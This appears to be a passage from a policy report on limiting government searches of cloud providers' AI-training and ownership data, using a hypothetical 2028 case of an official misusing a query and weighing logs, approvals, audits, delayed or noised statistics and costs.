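Suppose that in June 2028 the head of Larkmere, an American AI developer that also rents from Tessel, tells a Senate committee that Commerce is running its export rules badly. Two weeks later, a senior Commerce official who hopes to leak something damaging orders an analyst to find out what Larkmere is training and when it will finish. As a pretext, the official cites a Hong Kong fund's 6 percent stake in the company.

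| Safeguard | Effect on this query |
|---|---|
| Written reason | Doesn't stop it, since the fund's stake is real and the entry looks respectable |
| Approval by the analyst's supervisor | Probably doesn't stop it, since the supervisor may also work for the official |
| Approval by a lawyer from another office | Might stop it, if the lawyer asks why a 6 percent stake suggests control |
| Provider's review | Might narrow a demand that is too broad, but Tessel doesn't know the motive |
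| Limited results | Prevents most of the harm, since the cover story justifies only a question about ownership |
| Tamper-evident log | Doesn't stop it, but preserves the original reason and the date |
| Audit of every query | Comes too late to stop it, but may show that the fund invested years ago and that nobody checked its other investments |
| Notice to the customer | Comes later still, but Larkmere may connect the date with the testimony |
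| Public count | Neither stops it nor reveals it |

Limiting the results works best here because nobody has to guess the official's motive. The official would learn only that no barred firm controls Larkmere, which is no use to a journalist or a competitor. The official could still succeed with a better cover story, such as a claim that Larkmere's next model might help hackers, which would make a question about training look relevant. Requests for training details should therefore need approval from outside Commerce, preferably from a judge.

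The analyst might also refuse, since the log would carry the analyst's name. According to GAO, FinCEN's log for ownership data records whether a user is making a request on someone else's behalf. With that field, the analyst would have to either name the senior official or lie in a permanent record. The field would also protect the analyst if the official later denied giving the order.

The FBI needs special approval to search for information about politicians and journalists, and Commerce could require the same for searches on companies that have recently sued or criticized it. But most large AI developers comment on export rules, so this category might soon include nearly all of them. It would be simpler to treat every search on a large developer as sensitive.

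These safeguards would be much less effective if Commerce kept its own copy of every training report, because an administrator could then read Larkmere's report without giving a reason or involving a lawyer or provider.

### Publishing counts when few customers matter

Readers couldn't tell from the total of nearly 1,700 ownership searches who had been searched, because more than 6 million companies had filed reports by then. But probably no more than a few dozen companies rent enough chips to train a leading AI model. If Commerce reported one search for a very large customer in the spring of 2028, readers, perhaps including the company itself, might guess the customer's identity from news about its investors.

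Commerce could wait two or three years before publishing exact figures. By then most training runs would be over and many investigations closed. But voters and Congress might not learn of a surge in searches until after the officials responsible had left.

Commerce could also group the figures, for example by publishing one yearly total for customers of all sizes. Grouping fails if readers can subtract one total from another. If Commerce reported searching for 61 customers in a year and a separate table listed 60 outside the AI industry, readers would know the other was an AI company. Commerce would have to check each new table against all the figures that it and other agencies had already published.

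Another option is to add a small random number to each total. The Census Bureau used a related method for the 2020 census. In one common version, the published number of customers would be off by an average of two. Including a given company in the count would make any particular result at most 1.65 times as likely, so a reader could infer little about that company. An error of two hardly matters in a total of 61, but it would make a count of one or two violations meaningless. People might also distrust figures that an agency had deliberately changed.

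A confidential annex could give the relevant committees of Congress the exact numbers, the companies' names and the details of each violation. But members may not be able to discuss what they read, as Senator Wyden found with the surveillance court's secret opinion on filters.

These options work best together. Commerce could publish a yearly total promptly, give the details to Congress in an annex, and release them to the public after three years. It should publish the number of noncompliant queries promptly and exactly, because it mainly concerns officials' conduct and reveals little about any customer. In the rare cases where describing a violation would identify the company, the agency could delay the description but still count the violation.

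### Objections to the scheme

Some officials would say that these safeguards cost too much. If Commerce ran 200 searches a year and a lawyer spent half an hour on each, approvals would take 100 hours, and auditing every search would take about 50 more. Building the software and connecting it to the providers would take far more work at the start.

Collecting the data is likely to cost more than controlling searches of it. PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings* puts the saving from ending ownership reports at $9 billion a year, or roughly $280 for each company that no longer has to file. That figure covers what companies spent to comply with the reporting rules and excludes the controls on searching. Efforts to limit the total cost should therefore start with how many customers have to supply information.

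Investigators might also object to waiting for approval. A hacker can rent a server in the morning and abandon it by evening, so an official facing an urgent threat should be able to search first and have someone review the search within three days. Most export investigations last months, so a day or two for approval would make little difference. Financial investigators already work with the two-week cycle for requests to banks.

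Searches of the ownership database fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low. FinCEN attributed the decline to lawsuits, program changes and the March 2025 exemption, but the court orders that GAO lists came in December and January, too late to explain the first drop. The pilot users may have finished trying out the system, or the paperwork may have discouraged them. Commerce should ask its own users why they stop searching, which the FBI has not done systematically.

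Intelligence agencies would worry that written reasons could expose their sources, but the log doesn't have to contain the sensitive facts. Treasury's rule lets an agency record references to the information behind a request, so an entry can point to a classified file that only a cleared auditor may open. The provider doesn't need to see the reason.

The worry is still justified because the log itself is a target. In November 2026, FinCEN confirmed that someone had gained unauthorized access to some of its systems (ABC News, *Treasury's FinCEN says 'cybersecurity incident' includes 'unauthorized access' of some systems*, 2026). It took systems offline while it investigated (Otto, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*, 2026). Commerce could limit the damage from a similar intrusion by encrypting the company names in its log and keeping the key on a different system.

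The most basic objection is that the government shouldn't collect this data. The House Judiciary Committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), issued under Republican leadership, accuses federal law enforcement of gaining "virtually unchecked access" to private financial data. The report is partisan, but the risk it describes, that officials will use business records against political opponents, exists under either party. Safeguards could make things worse if they reassured Congress enough to approve collection it would otherwise have rejected.

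Query logs can't answer that objection because they don't show that the government needs the records. They can only make misuse less likely and easier to discover. Commerce should have to justify each type of record separately, and the case for letting it keep its own copy of ordinary customer files is weak. It could answer many of its questions through a comparison like the one for Aster Point, without a central database.

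Training reports are a harder case because a developer could divide a large training run among several providers so that none of them noticed its size. The full size would be visible only to someone who could combine the providers' figures. If the government has good reason to know about such runs, it may need to collect some data centrally. It could start with each customer's identity and approximate amount of computing, and ask for the schedule and technical details only when a customer's total across providers passed a threshold.
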